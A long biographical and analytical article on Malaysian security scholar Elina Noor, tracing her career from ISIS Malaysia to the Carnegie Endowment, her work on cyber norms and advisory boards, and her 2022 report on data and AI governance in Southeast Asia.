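# Elina Noor: career and work on cyber and AI governance

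## Education and posts, from Kuala Lumpur to Washington

Elina Noor is a Malaysian scholar of security and technology. She studies Southeast Asia, particularly how its governments and communities fare when larger powers compete over territory, trade and technology. She first worked on terrorism and foreign policy, then on cyber norms, the non-binding expectations of how states should behave in cyberspace. Since about 2022, much of her writing has been about AI governance, the laws, standards, policies and institutions that shape how people build and use AI. She spent most of her career at a think tank in Kuala Lumpur, moved to Honolulu and then to Washington, and is now a nonresident scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American research institution. She also served on the Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace and joined the United Nations Secretary-General's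 advisory board on disarmament.

### Law, then terrorism

Noor has a law degree from Oxford, a BA in Jurisprudence. She earned a master's in public international law (LLM) at the London School of Economics, graduating with distinction at the top of her class. She also has an MA in security studies from Georgetown University in Washington and received the Malaysian prime minister's Perdana Fellowship. These details are from her Carnegie Endowment biography, *Elina Noor*, which doesn't date the degrees.

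Noor's legal training is relevant to her later work. Public international law is the law between states, and much of the debate over cyber norms is about how far existing rules, such as those on sovereignty or the use of force, already cover an attack through a computer network.

Her early jobs were in Washington and had little to do with computers. According to *Elina Noor*, an older biography from the Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace, she researched terrorism with weapons of mass destruction at the Monterey Institute of International Studies' Center for Nonproliferation Studies. She then joined the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, to work on its project on American relations with the Islamic world as it took shape after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

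That order is probably incomplete. In *New Scholar Spotlight*, an essay Carnegie published when she joined, Noor (2023) writes that she began working on terrorism in Kuala Lumpur as the militant network Jemaah Islamiyah was becoming a threat in Southeast Asia, apparently before the 2001 attacks. The biographies list no Kuala Lumpur post that early. She also calls herself a "three-time Malaysian transplant" to Washington in the essay, so her career went back and forth more than a list of employers suggests.

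### ISIS Malaysia

The Institute of Strategic and International Studies (ISIS) Malaysia was founded on 8 April 1983 and has no connection with the armed group that shares its initials. It describes itself as an autonomous research organisation and as "mandated to advance Malaysia's strategic interests". Both descriptions seem fair. According to HATI, a Malaysian directory of non-profit organisations, the institute contributed to Vision 2020, the long-range development programme that Prime Minister Mahathir Mohamad launched in 1991, and was a consultant on the Knowledge-Based Economy Master Plan. The Commonwealth Oral History Project ranks it among Malaysia's most influential think tanks and singles out its standing on diplomacy.

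Noor's last position there was director of foreign policy and security studies. She held it by April 2016, when The Star, a Malaysian newspaper, profiled her, and still held it that June, when the Australian Institute of International Affairs (2016) listed her as director. She had probably given up the directorship by 2019, since the Global Commission, on which she sat from 2017 to 2019, describes her in its biography as a former director and a visiting fellow of the institute.

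Besides writing papers, the director heads a programme that consists largely of bringing people together, as ISIS Malaysia's *Foreign Policy & Security Studies* (2009) describes. It includes the Asia-Pacific Roundtable, a security conference whose backers have included a Malaysian banking group, a German political foundation and the Japanese embassy. The Asia Media Centre, a New Zealand service for journalists, notes that Noor worked closely with the Malaysian and other governments on strategic and regional issues, and regularly took part in an unofficial dialogue between Southeast Asia, Australia and New Zealand. She also commented in outlets including the *New Straits Times*, the *New York Times* and Al Jazeera.

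### Secretary of a Track Two network

Diplomats call meetings of this sort Track Two. They are unofficial talks among scholars and officials acting privately, and they feed into government diplomacy, which is called Track One. In Southeast Asia, Track One largely means the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), the region's intergovernmental organisation, and the ASEAN Regional Forum, where ASEAN members discuss security with outside powers including the United States and China.

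While at ISIS Malaysia, Noor was also secretary of the Council for Security Cooperation in the Asia Pacific (CSCAP), the Track Two counterpart to the Regional Forum. According to CSCAP's *About Us*, the council grew out of a meeting in Seoul in November 1992, where some two dozen strategic studies centres from ten countries decided that the region needed a more structured non-governmental process for building confidence between states. They spent eight months discussing the idea with officials and analysts, then agreed in Kuala Lumpur to found the council.

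Each participating country or territory has a member committee, and ISIS Malaysia leads the Malaysian one. The committees send people to study groups on problems such as energy security, human trafficking or peacekeeping. The groups draft recommendations, which the council passes to governments, mainly through the Regional Forum. Victoria University of Wellington's *The Council for Security Cooperation in the Asia-Pacific* stresses that officials attend in their private capacities. This lets them test an idea without committing their ministries to it, but it also means that no government has to act on what a study group recommends.

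Wan (2015), in *Securing the Asia-Pacific*, reported on the council's general conference in Mongolia around the time Noor was at ISIS Malaysia. He counted 20 member committees and around 1,000 individual members from nearly every country in the region. The United States, China, Russia and North Korea all took part, and few other security forums include all four.

Noor's biographies give the title of secretary without dates or duties, but the council's secretariat sits inside ISIS Malaysia, so the post presumably meant running the office that supports the committees, study groups and conferences. She would also have dealt with cyber security as a diplomatic question, if she was not already doing so. An undated Universiti Malaya note lists the council's priorities as cyber security, the "rules-based order", trade controls on nuclear materials and non-proliferation. Noor had begun in non-proliferation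 and was moving towards cyber security.

Although the network is unofficial, Noor learned her work among people close to government, and sometimes in it. The programme that ISIS Malaysia (2024) issued for a later CSCAP conference, held after Noor had left, gives some idea of these ties. Malaysia's foreign minister gave the keynote address, the chairman of ISIS Malaysia took part as the council's co-chair, and the speakers included a retired Thai general from his country's defence studies institute.

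### Writing on Malaysian foreign policy

In her longer foreign policy writing, Noor keeps some distance from that milieu. In May 2018 the Pakatan Harapan coalition, led by a returning Mahathir, won a general election, ending six decades of rule by one political bloc. The new government promised a "New Malaysia" abroad as well as at home. *Foreign and Security Policy in the new Malaysia*, Noor's analysis for the Lowy Institute in Sydney, examines how much would change under the government's own framework. She expected little to change. She welcomed a more democratic policymaking process, efforts at greater transparency and an attempt to lead on human rights internationally. But according to the summary of her argument in the Analysis & Policy Observatory's *Elina Noor*, these would have limited effect abroad without reform at home.

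Events in 2018 and 2019 offer some evidence for the link she drew between domestic and foreign affairs. In September 2018 Mahathir told the United Nations that Malaysia would ratify the remaining core human rights treaties. Two months later, facing protest from Malay groups, the government dropped its plan to join the convention against racial discrimination. In March 2019 it acceded to the Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, but it withdrew in April. The government reversed both commitments because it had not won enough support for them at home.

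Pakatan Harapan fell in early 2020, after less than two years in power, so the Lowy analysis's idea that deeper domestic reform would give Malaysia more weight abroad was never tested. Its forecast of continuity was also a fairly safe one for Malaysia. When another government took office in 2021, few analysts expected a fundamental change that time either, according to an article for which Noor gave comment and which is excerpted in NYSEAN's *Will Malaysia's ties with the EU improve under the new government?* (2021). Noor's explanation in the Lowy analysis of why outward ambition stalls is more interesting than the forecast.

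Her shorter pieces often discuss relations between Malaysia, its region and the great powers. The Lowy Institute's *Elina Noor* page collects several. In one, on Prime Minister Najib Razak's visit to the United States, she defended the relationship as valuable to both countries against critics who saw only the protests around the trip. In another, she objected to treating Southeast Asia as a prize for which Washington and Beijing compete, arguing that no relationship comes down to a choice between two sides.

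### Honolulu and Washington

After ISIS Malaysia, an institute with a mandate to serve Malaysia's interests, Noor joined the Daniel K. Inouye Asia-Pacific Center for Security Studies in Honolulu as an associate professor. The centre belongs to the US Department of Defense and runs courses for military officers and civilian officials from across the region. Her biographies do not give dates for the post, but it falls between June 2016 and September 2021.

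By September 2021 she was director of political-security affairs and deputy director of the Washington office at the Asia Society Policy Institute, the think tank of a New York organisation that promotes ties between Asia and the United States. Asia Times lists her under that title in its *Author Archives*, beside her article on AUKUS, the security partnership that Australia, Britain and the United States announced that month. The article opens with the reaction in Malaysia, where the prime minister voiced concern about regional stability and the foreign and defence ministers backed him.

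Noor's recorded work on AI begins in these years. The Carnegie Council's *Elina Noor* page lists a September 2022 podcast with her on ethics, digital technologies and AI in Southeast Asia. *Raising Standards*, a report on data and AI in five countries, also came out in 2022. Noor was for a time on the board of advisers of the Council's AI and equality initiative. The Council, in New York, is separate from the Carnegie Endowment, which she left to join in early 2023. The Asia Society (2023) named her successor that September.

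### Noor's own account of the path

The essay that marked Noor's arrival at Carnegie, dated 1 March 2023, is the nearest thing to an intellectual autobiography. It begins with the American "war on terror", which she writes abruptly changed security priorities and divided the world into those "with" and those "against". She spent twenty years studying terrorism and related issues. During that time, great-power rivalry was spreading into the governance of the global commons, the spaces that no single state owns, and she studied that too. She lists among her topics from that period the South China Sea dispute, the Trans-Pacific Partnership trade agreement, China's Belt and Road infrastructure programme, and the norms and laws for conduct in cyberspace.

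Noor writes that "the exercise, projection, and contestation of power" connects them. In her account, technology is the next and most acute case, because it affects politics, economics and military affairs at once. If the world divided again, this time between American and Chinese technology, Southeast Asia would have to manage incompatible systems while trying to profit from shifting supply chains. Noor wants the region's autonomy to mean more than staying out of the way. She argues that in societies so mixed in ethnicity, religion and language, data-driven technologies can help build a nation or split one. She sees digitalisation as a chance for the region's roughly 700 million people to question whether the international order serves them, and to help set its standards rather than accept them.

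An older biography supports Noor's account of a common thread in her career, which is a useful check because people tend to find a pattern in their past when they introduce themselves to a new employer. The Global Commission's biography, from several years earlier, lists her interests as US-Malaysia relations, cyber warfare and security, radicalisation and terrorism, and relations among major powers. It therefore already included both great-power politics and cyber security, but not AI. More surprisingly, the 2023 essay doesn't mention AI by name either, although she had been speaking about it in public for at least six months. She wrote of "digitalization" and "data-driven technologies", and seems to have thought of AI as one part of a larger question about who sets the rules.

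### The present post

Noor joined the Carnegie Endowment as a senior fellow in its Asia Program. Many biographies still give that title, but it is out of date. Carnegie listed her as a nonresident scholar by 3 February 2026 and still did in late November. Nonresident scholars at American think tanks normally keep an affiliation and publish with the institution but do not work there full time.

Her title changed no later than February 2026, and probably after June 2025. Noor (2025), a newspaper commentary on AI and local languages published on 29 June 2025, has "senior fellow" in the byline. Bylines can be out of date, however. Terrapinn's *Elina Noor* (2026), a speaker listing for a conference on submarine cables, still had the old title in June 2026, four months after Carnegie had dropped it.

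Neither an announcement of the change nor a new main post has been found. The Lowy Institute lists Noor as a nonresident fellow and the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada lists her as a distinguished fellow, but both still describe her as a senior fellow at Carnegie.

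## Advisory roles on cyberspace, war and disarmament

Alongside her think-tank posts, Noor has sat on three international advisory bodies. One proposed rules of conduct for cyberspace, another studied digital threats to civilians in war, and the third advises the UN Secretary-General on disarmament. Governments do not have to follow the advice of these bodies, as was also the case with the Track Two meetings she had helped to run from Kuala Lumpur.

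### How states agreed on cyber norms

In the late 1990s the UN General Assembly first expressed concern that information technology could upset international stability. It later assigned the subject to Groups of Governmental Experts, panels from a limited number of states that could report only what every member accepted. Six such groups met between 2004 and 2021. The early ones achieved little. According to Kastelic (2026), in *Rules, norms and principles of responsible State behaviour*, a history from the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), the experts reported in 2010 that states lacked a shared understanding of norms and recommended more talks. In 2013 they agreed that international law applies in cyberspace. The fourth group went further in 2015, agreeing on eleven voluntary norms, and the General Assembly, without a vote, called on all member states to be guided by them.

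The sixth group explained in the UN General Assembly's *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts on Advancing Responsible State Behaviour* (2021) that the norms exist alongside international law and don't forbid anything it permits.

Suppose hackers black out part of one country and the attack seems to come from computers in another. Under the eleven norms, the victim's government should weigh all the relevant information before it blames anyone, and the other government should respond if asked to help stop the attack. If the other government ordered the blackout itself, in breach of international law, it has also broken the norm against damaging critical infrastructure, the services on which a society depends. The victim can't go to court over a broken norm, but it can cite the norm as a standard that other governments have accepted when it accuses the culprit or imposes sanctions.

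States disagree about whether this is enough. From 2021 to 2025 they debated it in a UN working group that, unlike the expert groups, was open to every member state. Russia, Cuba and Nicaragua said that voluntary norms could not keep the peace. Iran and Cuba objected that too few countries had helped to write them. Russia and several allies proposed a binding treaty, while Canada, Germany, the United States and others replied that the problem was poor compliance with existing commitments. Delegations spoke on the subject more than 800 times over eleven sessions, by Kastelic's account, but agreed on no new norms.

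### The Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace

The Commission tried to add to the UN's list from outside the UN. Two think tanks organised it, the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies in the Netherlands and the EastWest Institute in the United States. It launched in February 2017 with the Dutch foreign minister, Bert Koenders, as its patron. Its first funders were Microsoft, the Internet Society and Koenders's ministry. The 28 commissioners came from 16 countries and included former officials, internet engineers and academics. Noor and Khoo Boon Hui of Singapore were the only two from Southeast Asia.

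The Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace was tasked with proposing norms for states and for companies and other private actors, who build and run most of the internet. Its final report, *Advancing Cyberstability* (2019), proposes eight. Among other things, they would prohibit disrupting the technical systems behind elections, tampering with products before they reach users, and retaliatory hacking by private companies. The report is a collective text that names Noor only as a commissioner, so no individual norm can be credited to her.

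The first norm protects the "public core" of the internet, an idea that the Dutch researcher Dennis Broeders put forward in 2015. Under this norm, nobody should deliberately do substantial damage to the core's "general availability or integrity", or knowingly let others do so. The core consists largely of shared systems, including the equipment that routes data, the domain name system that matches web addresses to machines, the cryptographic keys that prove a website is genuine, and the cables, software and data centres that support them.

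The norm does not cover accidental damage or damage too limited to affect the general population. A spy agency would probably not breach it by breaking into one foreign ministry's router, but would by corrupting the domain name system for a whole country. The commissioners wrote that states supporting the norm could still conduct narrower operations. They thought the norm was necessary because the 2015 norms protected critical infrastructure without making clear whether that included the internet's own systems. Many people take "critical infrastructure" to mean things like power supply and banking.

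States took up part of the idea. In 2021 the UN experts gave "the technical infrastructure essential to the general availability or integrity of the Internet" as an example of critical infrastructure. They also listed electoral processes, another of the Commission's concerns. A few months earlier, a working group open to all states had endorsed similar wording about the internet. The resemblance is unlikely to be a coincidence, since the Netherlands, France, Singapore, Switzerland, Estonia and Japan had all backed the Commission as partners or sponsors, and each had an expert in the 2021 group.

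But the UN text included the public core only as an example under an existing norm. Each state still decides what it regards as critical, and the text dropped the duties on private actors. India, the Netherlands and Canada raised the public core again in the 2021–2025 working group. By then the Commission could no longer argue for it, because its secretariat had closed after a last series of papers in December 2021, according to HCSS's *Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace (GCSC)*.

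### The Red Cross board on digital threats

ICT4Peace, a Swiss foundation, lists Noor as a member of the Global Advisory Board on digital threats to civilians at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war and helps people caught up in conflict. The ICRC's president convened and chaired the board from 2021 to 2023. Its brief included the growing use of AI in cyber and information operations, according to Digital Watch's *ICRC Global Advisory Board on digital threats during conflicts*, which reported on the launch at the time.

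The board had 18 leaders and experts. Its final report, the ICRC's *Protecting Civilians Against Digital Threats During Armed Conflict*, came out in October 2023 with four principles and 25 recommendations for warring parties, states, technology companies and humanitarian organisations. Much of the concern was that armed forces blur the line between civilian and military by increasingly relying on civilian networks and volunteers, who may then become targets. ICRC staff stressed this danger when they presented the report in *Protecting civilians against digital threats* (Droege and Gisel, 2023).

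BI.ZONE's *ICRC releases a report on digital threats during armed conflict* (2023) summarises one recommendation as a call for warring parties to preserve civilians' access to the internet. BI.ZONE, a Russian cyber security firm, was a member of the board. People in a war zone may depend on a connection to find shelter, receive warnings or reach their families. The law of war protects that connection only in part. It forbids attacks on civilian objects, but a telephone network that an army also uses can become a lawful target, and a government that switches off its own network has not carried out an attack in the usual legal sense. A duty to keep civilians online would apply in both cases. Like the cyber norms, though, the recommendation depends on warring parties choosing to follow it.

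Governments have since taken up the subject, but it is unclear whether they drew on the board's text. In October 2024 the International Conference of the Red Cross and Red Crescent, in which states take part alongside the movement's own societies, adopted a resolution on protecting civilians from digital operations in war. According to the RCRC Conference, the resolution opened the way to a series of talks in 2025 and 2026, co-chaired by Ghana, Luxembourg, Mexico and Switzerland. The ICRC, which convened the board, is also a partner in the initiative behind the talks, and this may be the only connection between the board and the talks.

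### The UN disarmament board

The General Assembly created the Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters in 1978 to advise the Secretary-General, who chooses its 15 members from all regions. They meet twice a year, in New York and Geneva, to discuss questions from the Secretary-General, and the chair replies in a private report. The members are also the trustees of UNIDIR, so Noor has a formal link to one of the main centres of research on cyber norms.

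The board used to include many serving ambassadors to the Conference on Disarmament, the UN's negotiating forum in Geneva, which has been deadlocked for years. Olga Pellicer, a Mexican diplomat who was a member from 2008 to 2014, recalls in an essay in *Celebrating 45 years of the Secretary-General's Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters* (Oosterwijk, 2023) that the deadlock spread to the board. By 2023, she writes, the UN had mostly stopped appointing such ambassadors, and members could speak more freely. The change also left more places for scholars.

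Noor joined the UN Secretary-General's disarmament advisory board after moving to Carnegie in 2023, judging by her job title in APLN's undated announcement, *Elina Noor Appointed to UN Secretary-General’s Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters*. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, included her in its January 2026 membership list, *Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters* (2026), and still listed her in June. It gave her location as Singapore and her title as "senior fellow", although Carnegie had already changed her title.

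It is hard for outsiders to tell whether governments act on the board's advice, because its full reports are private and the General Assembly receives only an annual account of its activities. It is also unconfirmed whether the board has taken up military AI during Noor's membership. It has the expertise to do so, because another member, Thompson Chengeta, is a professor of law and AI technologies.

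While Noor was at the Asia Society, ICT4Peace appointed her a senior adviser and a lecturer at its academy. From 2022 to 2024, she also served on the research committee of the Global Forum on Cyber Expertise, which coordinates training and assistance in cyber security.

### Noor's own views on cyber security

Noor's own views are clearer in a September 2022 interview with Anja Kaspersen than in any of the collective reports. The interview, for the Carnegie Council podcast *Ethics, Digital Technologies, & AI*, turns to cyber security in its second half. Noor joked that glaciers sometimes move faster than ASEAN, but she thought it had been fairly quick on cyber norms. Since 2018, the region, led by Singapore, had run many courses to teach officials what they were expected to do under the norms.

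She was less happy about who had negotiated the norms. Only three of the then ten ASEAN members, Indonesia, Malaysia and Singapore, had sat in the UN expert groups. "Three out of ten is a start. It is not a great start," she said. Her count must cover more than one group, since Malaysia had sat in an earlier group but not in the last one, which included Indonesia and Singapore. She added that some countries in the region were still working out which industries to classify as critical infrastructure. Until a government has done that, it can't do much with the norms that protect such infrastructure.

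Access has improved since then. All eleven ASEAN members, including Timor-Leste, which joined in October 2025, can take part in the Global Mechanism, which UNIDIR (2026) describes as a permanent and open forum. It succeeded the working group and held its first substantive meeting in July 2026. Singapore's ambassador, Burhan Gafoor, had chaired the working group, according to IISD, a Canadian research institute. ASEAN also now has its own checklist for putting the norms into practice. Even so, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Vietnam were the only ASEAN members to speak on norms ten times or more during the working group's four years. Foreign ministries with few staff can make only limited use of a seat, so Noor's call for more training and shared knowledge still applies.

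She also observed that some of the region's governments think mainly of phishing and cybercrime, while the more technologically advanced have also dealt with hacking groups that work for foreign states. She considered this difference natural, given how much their capabilities vary, and welcomed efforts to share experience so that every country had a common baseline.

Noor thought two security problems received too little attention, one of which was the digital side of the South China Sea dispute, where China and several Southeast Asian states have competing claims. She said that in about 2009 hackers moved beyond surveillance and information gathering to more aggressive operations that still fell below the threshold of armed conflict. A government that treats the contest at sea and the one on its networks as separate will therefore misread both. Noor named no incidents, so the date rests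 on her own reading, though she allowed that officials might be keeping quiet on purpose.

Noor's other example was peacekeeping. Southeast Asian countries send a fair number of troops on missions abroad, and the soldiers' personal information and the data they handle in conflict zones need protection. Noor had seen no public discussion of this in the region. This is the more original of her two examples because it concerns something Southeast Asian states do themselves and has little to do with great-power rivalry.

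After asking for more talk about security, Noor doubted whether security was always the right way to look at digital questions. Kaspersen asked whether conflict was becoming digital or whether experts were turning digital matters into security ones, and suggested that "over-securitization" might be the better subject. Noor agreed, saying she had found herself caught between those two framings and wondered whether there were others. ASEAN governments tend to talk about the digital economy and avoid peace and security, and critics often blame them for this. Noor thought their avoidance might be worth a closer look and that there might be a middle ground.

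This is compatible with her two examples. Peacekeepers' data and operations in the South China Sea are security matters on almost any definition, while a payment app or an online school need not be. But she did not try to define what counts as a security matter, and told Kaspersen that she was still thinking about the question.

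## The 2022 report on data and AI in five countries

In July 2022, Noor and Mark Bryan Manantan of the Pacific Forum, a research institute in Honolulu, published *Raising Standards*, a long report on data and AI in five Southeast Asian countries. The report examines what governments and companies do with information about people, and who decides. Noor had worked on cyber norms for years, but this report looks at digital questions mostly from angles other than security. It seems to be her first long work on AI governance, though she had been moving toward the subject for at least eighteen months.

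### How Noor came to the subject

In January 2021 Noor, by then at the Asia Society, wrote an article for the Asia Global Institute in Hong Kong ahead of the first meeting of ASEAN's digital ministers. She complained that governments and companies in the region discussed technology mainly in economic terms, such as how automation would affect jobs or how to get small firms online, and paid less attention to who designed the systems and whom the data left out. Information on minority and indigenous communities was often poor or missing, and some communities in Thailand had begun to run their own censuses, with very different questions from the national survey. Noor also mentioned the charge, which she attributed to others, that data extraction is the new colonialism. The title of the accompanying podcast, *Technology and Great-Power Competition in Southeast Asia*, is closer to her earlier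 work.

By September 2022 Noor was making the charge of colonialism herself. In the Carnegie Council interview, Kaspersen noticed that she had spoken of decolonising technology and asked whether she thought it was colonial to begin with. Noor laughed and said the phrase might have been a Freudian slip, then defended it.

She also explained how her thinking had changed. She had become interested in justice through international law, but early in her career she took what she called the "conventional route" into think tanks and geopolitics. During the Covid lockdowns she had time to reflect, and the murder of George Floyd by a Minneapolis police officer in May 2020 made her think about imbalances of power, first in the United States and then in the world. She began to ask what it meant for her region to be a market for technology that other countries produce. The 2021 article, published eight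 months after the murder, fits this account. This account is more personal than the one in her essay for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace six months later, though both are about power.

Noor and Manantan compare geotagging, biometric surveillance and the sale of personal data to record-keeping in colonial Southeast Asia, where administrators and merchants took censuses, drew maps and described local customs. They argue that these colonial records fixed communities in stereotypes, which then helped to justify conquest. In the interview, Noor added that power is concentrated in Silicon Valley and increasingly in Shenzhen, while much of the data comes from Asia, Africa and Latin America.

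The colonial framing works less well when the exploitation is domestic. In one of the report's most detailed cases, the Indonesian ride-hailing company Gojek cut drivers' bonuses during a price war with its rival Grab, and drivers had to work longer to reach their daily targets. Some responded by faking their phones' locations, and strikes forced the company to change some of its policies. An Indonesian firm was using data to control Indonesian workers. Noor's 2021 article offers a possible answer by extending "Global South" to people anywhere whom capitalism and colonialism oppress. But if the idea is that broad, "colonial" adds little to "exploitative". Her narrower claim, that a few foreign companies and institutions set terms which the region has little power to change, is easier to check.

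### A year of research

Noor and Manantan worked on the report for a year. It has ten country chapters, one on data and one on AI for each of Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Vietnam. The authors read laws and strategies and consulted people whom they call "informants" and do not name in the text. They had three questions:

- What policies govern data in each country, and what do these mean for AI?
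- How have data and AI affected government, the economy and society?
- How could the five countries contribute more to international rules and standards?

An Australian foreign ministry programme for cooperation on cyber and critical technology paid for the project, so a government outside the region funded a call for the region to rely less on outsiders. The authors take sole responsibility for the contents, and nothing in their recommendations obviously favours Australia. The programme already covered both cyber and AI, which may help explain how Noor, a cyber specialist, came to write about AI. According to the Asia Society Policy Institute's *Beyond the Buzz*, speakers at the launch included an official from UNESCO, the UN's educational and cultural agency, and a policy executive from Amazon Web Services, which sells cloud computing in the region.

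The most important of the report's seven findings is that there was little public debate about what AI should be for, beyond growth and better public services. All five governments had plans for AI and expected it to bring both. Noor and Manantan thought the aim should be human dignity, with growth only a means to it.

The authors also found that the governments had borrowed many of their ideas from abroad. The European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, had influenced the debate in all five countries. Malaysia's AI roadmap used terms such as "explainability" and "transparency" without clarifying what they would mean in Malaysia. The authors accepted that borrowing is convenient and not necessarily bad, but they objected that these ideas came from places with different histories and societies and did not always make sense locally.

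Southeast Asian countries had little part in writing the originals. Singapore had a vote on the main international standards committee for AI, Indonesia was an observer, and the other three countries took no part. The authors cited a 2020 survey of 214 initiatives on AI ethics and governance, 58 per cent of which came from Europe and North America. They wanted the region to bring historians, linguists and artists into its own discussions, and to learn from Africa and Latin America. African scholars, for example, had applied *ubuntu*, the idea that people exist through their relations with others, to the ethics of AI.

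### Agency and the other principles

The report includes a "policy playbook" with five principles: agency, care, equity, inclusion and reliability. Care involves documenting the harm data and AI cause so that governments and developers can prevent it. Equity is about using technology to correct discrimination, and inclusion is about letting a wider range of people shape the rules. For reliability, the authors suggest teaching engineers to design for security and dignity from the start, and keeping a public database of how past systems became biased.

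Agency has the broadest meaning. For individuals, it means knowing what happens to their data and being able to see or delete it. For a community, it means helping to design an AI system instead of just answering the developers' survey. For a country, it means helping to write international standards as well as following them. These kinds of agency can conflict, because a government that gains more freedom to set its own rules may use it to give citizens less control.

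The report addresses this conflict by recommending that governments be held to the standards they set for others. Malaysia shows why the authors wanted this. Its Personal Data Protection Act of 2010 covers only commercial transactions and exempts the federal and state governments. In 2021 hackers offered for sale the records of four million Malaysians, apparently from the national registration department. In May 2022 apparently the same sellers advertised another 22.5 million records and posted the home affairs minister's own details. The minister denied that anyone had breached the department's database. Even if someone had, the act would not have applied to the department. Meanwhile, the government was planning a digital identity scheme that would link public and private databases.

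Noor and Manantan therefore proposed that governments should meet similar standards of care to everyone else, subject to narrow restrictions. Malaysia's data protection department had already asked the public about this idea in 2020. The recommendation does not specify who would enforce the rules against a government, which is a serious gap. Their Indonesia chapter covers enforcement better. It describes a draft law that put a minister in charge of enforcement, and specialists' objection that even strong rules mean little without a regulator independent of the executive. Malaysia amended its data protection act in 2024 to make reporting breaches compulsory, but kept the exemption for government.

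### Privacy among neighbours

Privacy is the authors' main example of a concept that translates poorly. They write that the word's individualistic meaning can seem alien in close-knit communities, and that translators may have to settle for awkward approximations. Noor explained in the Carnegie Council interview that people in some communities make a point of knowing what their neighbours are doing because they feel responsible for them. An outsider might find this intrusive, but the neighbours may think of it as care.

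If a clinic wanted to train an AI system on medical records from a village like this, a law based on individual consent would require it to ask each patient. But the records of half the families may reveal much about the other half, such as how common an inherited illness is, and nobody would have asked the village as a whole. The report recommended that countries consider communal as well as individual approaches to data. It suggested data trusts, whose trustees have a legal duty to use people's data rights on their behalf, and cooperatives, whose members decide together. It also recommended that researchers start from concepts that already exist in local languages instead of translating "privacy" from English.

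The report's evidence on privacy is mixed. Informants in Indonesia said that people often saw privacy as a Western notion and readily gave out their birth dates and contact details. Yet the same chapter mentions accounts of household privacy in Java and Bali from before the colonial period, when privacy developed there as a legal concept. In Malaysia, more than 35,000 people and organisations answered a 2020 consultation on digital identity. Almost all thought the scheme would be beneficial, but data privacy was among their top three concerns. Southeast Asians clearly do have ideas of privacy, though they may differ more over whom they want privacy from.

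Governments could misuse this argument. In the 1990s Mahathir and Singapore's Lee Kuan Yew answered criticism over human rights by appealing to "Asian values", which they said put the community before the individual. A government could defend facial recognition the same way. Regional values already feature in official talk about AI. The Tech for Good Institute's *Promoting Regional Cooperation for Responsible AI Deployment* quotes Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, calling for innovation "proudly shaped by Southeast Asian values". Anwar was speaking of trust and equity, but others could use the phrase to defend surveillance.

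Noor and Manantan do not excuse surveillance on these grounds. During the pandemic, machines in several Vietnamese cities gave out free rice and used facial recognition to check who was collecting it. Noor and Manantan saw little public concern, which they thought the health crisis and worries about food might explain. They also thought people might ask more questions as they learned more about the technology. They want people in Vietnam to be more aware of facial recognition, yet they want villagers' relaxed attitude to what the neighbours know to be respected as a different view of privacy. They do not explain how to tell a different value from a lack of information.

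Their principle of agency could help. Neighbours generally know that they are watching and learning about each other, but people in a government database often cannot see what it contains or get out of it. A communal idea of privacy might therefore justify telling the village that someone is ill, but not giving the police everyone's medical records. The idea also has limits inside the village. The Indonesia chapter mentions refugees and transgender people who have fled violence or abuse, and some of them may need protection from a watchful community.

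### Languages outside the dataset

The report gives several examples of datasets that leave people out, a common complaint among critics of AI. Malaysia's 2016 household income survey did not include the *orang asli*, the indigenous people of the peninsula, who numbered about 178,000. Indonesia required an electronic identity card for Covid vaccination, but members of remote tribes often lacked the papers to get one. An AI system trained on records like these is likely to work badly for the people missing from them.

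Noor told Kaspersen that some indigenous communities in Oceania, the Pacific and North America had declined requests to add their languages to datasets because the languages were sacred to them and they wanted to keep them to themselves. She thought governments should at least consider such wishes, and that Southeast Asia had barely begun to do so. Communities that have been oppressed may not trust a government with their data even when it means well. Noor pointed to the movement for indigenous data sovereignty, which holds that indigenous peoples have a right to own and control data about their communities and land. She added that this approach might not work as well in Southeast Asia as in North America.

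People can want better data on a community and still let it refuse collection, as long as the community has a say in what others collect and how they use it. In Vietnam, the non-governmental organisation CIRUM worked with 19 ethnic minority groups to record how land development affected them. The authors credit this work with helping bring about a 2017 forestry law and the return of customary land rights. CIRUM plotted those rights on Google Maps, and an indigenous network in Malaysia used Google's tools for a similar project. Both projects therefore depended on an American technology company, although elsewhere in the report the authors worry about the power of such companies.

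Languages are harder to deal with than land because it is less clear who can decide for all the speakers. Elders may want to keep their language out of a dataset, while younger speakers may want a phone that understands it. Noor did not say who should decide, and the question has become more practical now that developers are building language models for the region.

### Borrowed rules

In *Governance of artificial intelligence in Southeast Asia* (*Global Policy*), Keith (2024) asked why Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand and Vietnam had not joined the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental body whose only Southeast Asian member was Singapore. He compared the four countries' AI policies with those of two members, Singapore and Australia. This comparison can help check whether Southeast Asian governments borrowed their ideas about AI, because if they did, their policies should resemble those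 of other countries. Keith analysed the texts himself and also used topic modelling, in which a computer identifies the subjects a document emphasises by finding groups of words that tend to occur together.

The policies were largely compatible. The main difference was that the partnership, Singapore and Australia put more emphasis on ethics, while the other four countries put more on human capital, meaning people's skills and training. Keith thought the partnership's membership process and its limited translations might also have kept countries out.

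This could count against Noor and Manantan, because a region that already agrees with the partnership on ethics may not need standards of its own. But the policies would also be similar if governments had copied them. The comparison cannot show whether a government shares a principle or has only adopted the wording, and it does not measure how people in a village understand privacy. On balance, it fits the complaint about borrowing without proving it. The emphasis on skills also fits the report's finding that governments see AI mainly in terms of economic development.

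Keith disagrees more clearly with Noor and Manantan about what to do. He suggests global bodies could attract more Southeast Asian countries by emphasising ethics less and skills more, whereas Noor and Manantan thought the region's governments were discussing ethics too little. His advice might well bring in more governments, but it would not help communities those governments overlook.

Noor and Manantan's complaint is hard to disprove by comparing policies, because they could attribute similarities to borrowing and differences to local values. Looking at what happens when a country tries to apply a borrowed rule is more useful. Thailand began drafting an AI law in 2023 with the EU's AI Act as its template, then made little progress for two years. *What is Shaping Artificial Intelligence (AI) Governance Policies in Southeast Asia?*, a February 2026 review from Fulcrum, reports that the agency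 in charge later said the draft needed refining to suit local circumstances. Thailand still had no clear date for passing the law.

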